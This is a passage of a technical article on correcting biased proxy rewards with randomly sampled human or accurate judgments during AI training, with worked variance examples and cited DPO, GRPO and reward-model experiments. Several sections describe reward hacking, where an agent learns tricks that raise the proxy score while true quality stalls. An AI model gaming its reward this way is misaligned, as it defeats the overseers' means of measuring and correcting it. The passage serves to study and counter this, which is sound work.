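The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the proxy is. If f is the proxy score and y is the accurate judgment of a random attempt, the first mean has expected value E[f] and the second has E[y] − E[f], so their sum has expected value E[y]. The proof depends on both samples being drawn at random from the same set of attempts.

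Because the samples are separate, their variances add:

variance = σ_f² / N + (σ_y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_yσ_f) / n

Here σ_f and σ_y are the standard deviations of the two scores, and ρ is their correlation. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.5, the correlation is 0.8, N is 10,000 and n is 100. The variance of the gap is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.40 = 0.10, so

variance = 0.25 / 10,000 + 0.10 / 100 = 0.001025

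The standard error is the square root of 0.001025, about 0.032. With the 100 judgments alone, it would be 0.5 / √100 = 0.050. Reaching 0.032 without the proxy would take 0.25 / 0.001025 ≈ 244 judgments.

More proxy scores would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only lower the standard error from 0.0320 to 0.0316. The number of judgments and the correlation matter much more. A poor proxy can even make the estimate noisier than the judgments alone, unless the trainer gives it less weight:

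mean judgment on the n attempts + λ × (mean proxy score on the N attempts − mean proxy score on the n attempts)

When λ is 1, this is the same as the first formula. Any other λ fixed in advance also leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two proxy means have the same expected value. The table shows how many judgments would be needed without the correction to match the precision of 100 judgments with it.

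| Correlation | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 909 | 940 |
| 0.8 | 244 | 273 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 133 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 104 |

Real AI judges can fall in the lower part of this table. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) simulated corrections with human labels for 10% of the cases in two related tasks. An uncorrected AI judge made the human labels worth 2% more than they were alone in one task and 40% less in the other. The 95% confidence intervals still contained the true average about 95% of the time, so the poor judge made the result less precise but didn't bias it.

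### From a corrected average to a corrected update

The same correction applies to a training update, because an update is also an average over attempts. The trainer calculates the update from the proxy on many attempts, then adds the average difference between the judgment-based and proxy-based updates on the attempts that were judged.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, did this for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They imitated a poor AI judge by reversing 40% of the preference labels in a dataset, then restored the true labels for a random 20% of the pairs. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat a comparison answer. Where there were two randomness settings, it shows the result for the lower one.

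| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Corrected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |

The correction recovered most of the loss from bad labels, but Xia and colleagues did not compare it with training on the 20% of true labels alone. Reversing 40% of evenly balanced labels leaves a correlation of 0.2 with the true ones, and at that correlation the plain correction gives a noisier average than the true labels alone. So the AI labels may have added nothing. In a related method, giving the human labels extra weight raised the win rate on summaries from 71.7% to 77.6%, which also suggests that the plain correction gave them too little weight.

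Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, did include training on human labels alone. Their method accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. It keeps a fraction 1 − a of the proxy's bias, and with plenty of proxy scores the best value of a is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the proxy's bias in the update, and S/n is the lowest variance that an unbiased correction can have with n judgments. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, a is 0.5 with 100 judgments and 0.9 with 900. The judgments' influence therefore grows as they accumulate, but it never becomes total.

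Frankel and colleagues trained reward models with human labels for 5% of the comparisons and labels from another reward model for the rest. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons.

| Other model's agreement with people | Human labels alone | Labels mixed | Unbiased correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
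| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Mixing the labels did worse than using the human labels alone once agreement fell to 66%, but neither correction did worse at any level of agreement. In the last row, the model's labels match the human labels only half the time, which is chance level, so they add no information. The five-point gain must come from something else, such as smaller and steadier updates, and the same effect may explain part of the gains in the other rows.

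They also tested the method in GRPO on school mathematics problems, with a correctness check for some prompts and only a reward model's score for the rest. With checks on 5% of prompts, the trained model solved 72.1% of new problems, about two percentage points more than with the unbiased correction. Training on the checked prompts alone did worse than either method.

### Unrepresentative samples, new tricks and late verdicts

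The correction becomes biased if the judged attempts aren't a random sample. Suppose every change passes the tests, and maintainers would approve 90% of simple changes and 10% of complex ones. If half the changes are simple and half are complex, the true approval rate is 50%. But if four in five reviews go to simple changes, the corrected estimate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

The trainer can correct this by weighting each review by the inverse of its chance of selection, but only if that chance is known and never zero. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops a method that uses AI judgments to guide which cases people audit, and its estimate of the average human label remains valid whenever the auditing stops. If maintainers review whatever looks interesting, the trainer doesn't have the probabilities needed to weight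 their reviews.

Even with a random sample, the correlation can fall as the model learns to score higher on the proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A new model gives the worst one only 2% of the time. Suppose the three proxy scores are 0.58, 0.40 and 0.64. The correlation between score and quality is 0.85 at first, because the model almost always gives one of the first two answers, and their proxy scores are in the right order. If training raises the third answer's share to 50% and leaves the other two at 25% each, the correlation falls to −0.32. Fresh random judgments would still remove the bias, but with λ at 1 the estimate would be noisier than one from the judgments alone.

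*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a similar separation in training. One grader agreed with a reference panel of stronger judges on 76–82% of the original model's answers, and another agreed on 92%. The training reward and the panel's scores rose together under the stronger grader, but under the weaker one the reward kept rising sharply while the panel's scores leveled off.

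Late verdicts are worse because they can bias the correction as well as make it noisier. Suppose the maintainers' verdicts averaged 0.05 below the test score two weeks ago, and the agent has since learned a trick that widens the gap to 0.30. A correction based on the old verdicts subtracts only 0.05, which leaves 0.25 of undeserved credit. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects rewards using error rates from a fixed set of examples, and those rates can go out of date in the same way.

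*Doubly robust* methods can reuse old judgments by weighting each gap between the judgment and the proxy's prediction by how much more likely the current model is than the old one to produce that attempt. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) explains that the weighted gaps correct the proxy's prediction. Either the proxy or the weights must be right, because the gaps average zero under any weights if the proxy is right, and remove the proxy's error if the weights are right. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this to preference training, where only the preference model or the reference policy has to be correct. But neither condition holds when the agent has learned to exploit the proxy with a trick the old model never used, because the proxy is wrong and there are no old judgments of that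 trick to weight.

### How many judgments are enough

The variance formula gives a sampling rate for estimating an average at the lowest cost:

n / N = √((variance of the gap / variance of the proxy) × (cost of a proxy score / cost of a judgment))

In the worked example, the variance of the gap is 0.4 times the variance of the proxy. If a judgment costs 1,000 times as much as a proxy score, it is best to judge 2% of attempts, since √(0.4/1,000) = 0.02.

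Training needs more than one good average because each update changes the model. If an update uses 512 attempts, judging 2% of them gives about ten judgments, and the standard error rises to about 0.10. Pooling judgments from ten updates would bring it back to about 0.03, but most of those judgments would be of older versions of the model.

Rare tricks require even more judgments. If a trick appears in 1% of attempts, a random sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time, and the proxy reinforces the trick without correction. When the sample does include an attempt that uses the trick, that single judgment counts as much as 100 of the 10,000 proxy scores. The correction is right on average, but it comes in infrequent, large updates.

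Adding true labels to the training data is not enough. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on mathematics problems using each model's own most common answer as a stand-in for the right one. Training collapsed after early gains, even when they supplied true answers for a random 20% of problems. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 36.5% without any true answers and 35.5% with them. Training on that 20% alone worked better than combining it with the unreliable labels.

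In that experiment, each true answer corrected only its own problem. A sampled correction also uses the gap between the cheap and accurate judgments to adjust the update from the unjudged attempts. The failure is therefore evidence against mixing labels, but it doesn't show that sampled correction fails. When Wang and colleagues used a small classifier to choose which problems to label and which to discard, 20% of the true answers gave an average of 43.6%, close to the 44.6% from labeling everything. With a smaller model, 40% of the true answers were enough to match full labeling.

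None of these experiments establishes a minimum sampling rate for a model that is learning to exploit its proxy. Frankel and colleagues' GRPO experiment comes closest, but it checked at least 5% of prompts, and the checks were instant. The coding agent's maintainers review 2% of attempts and answer two weeks later, so the experiment covered neither their sampling rate nor their delay.
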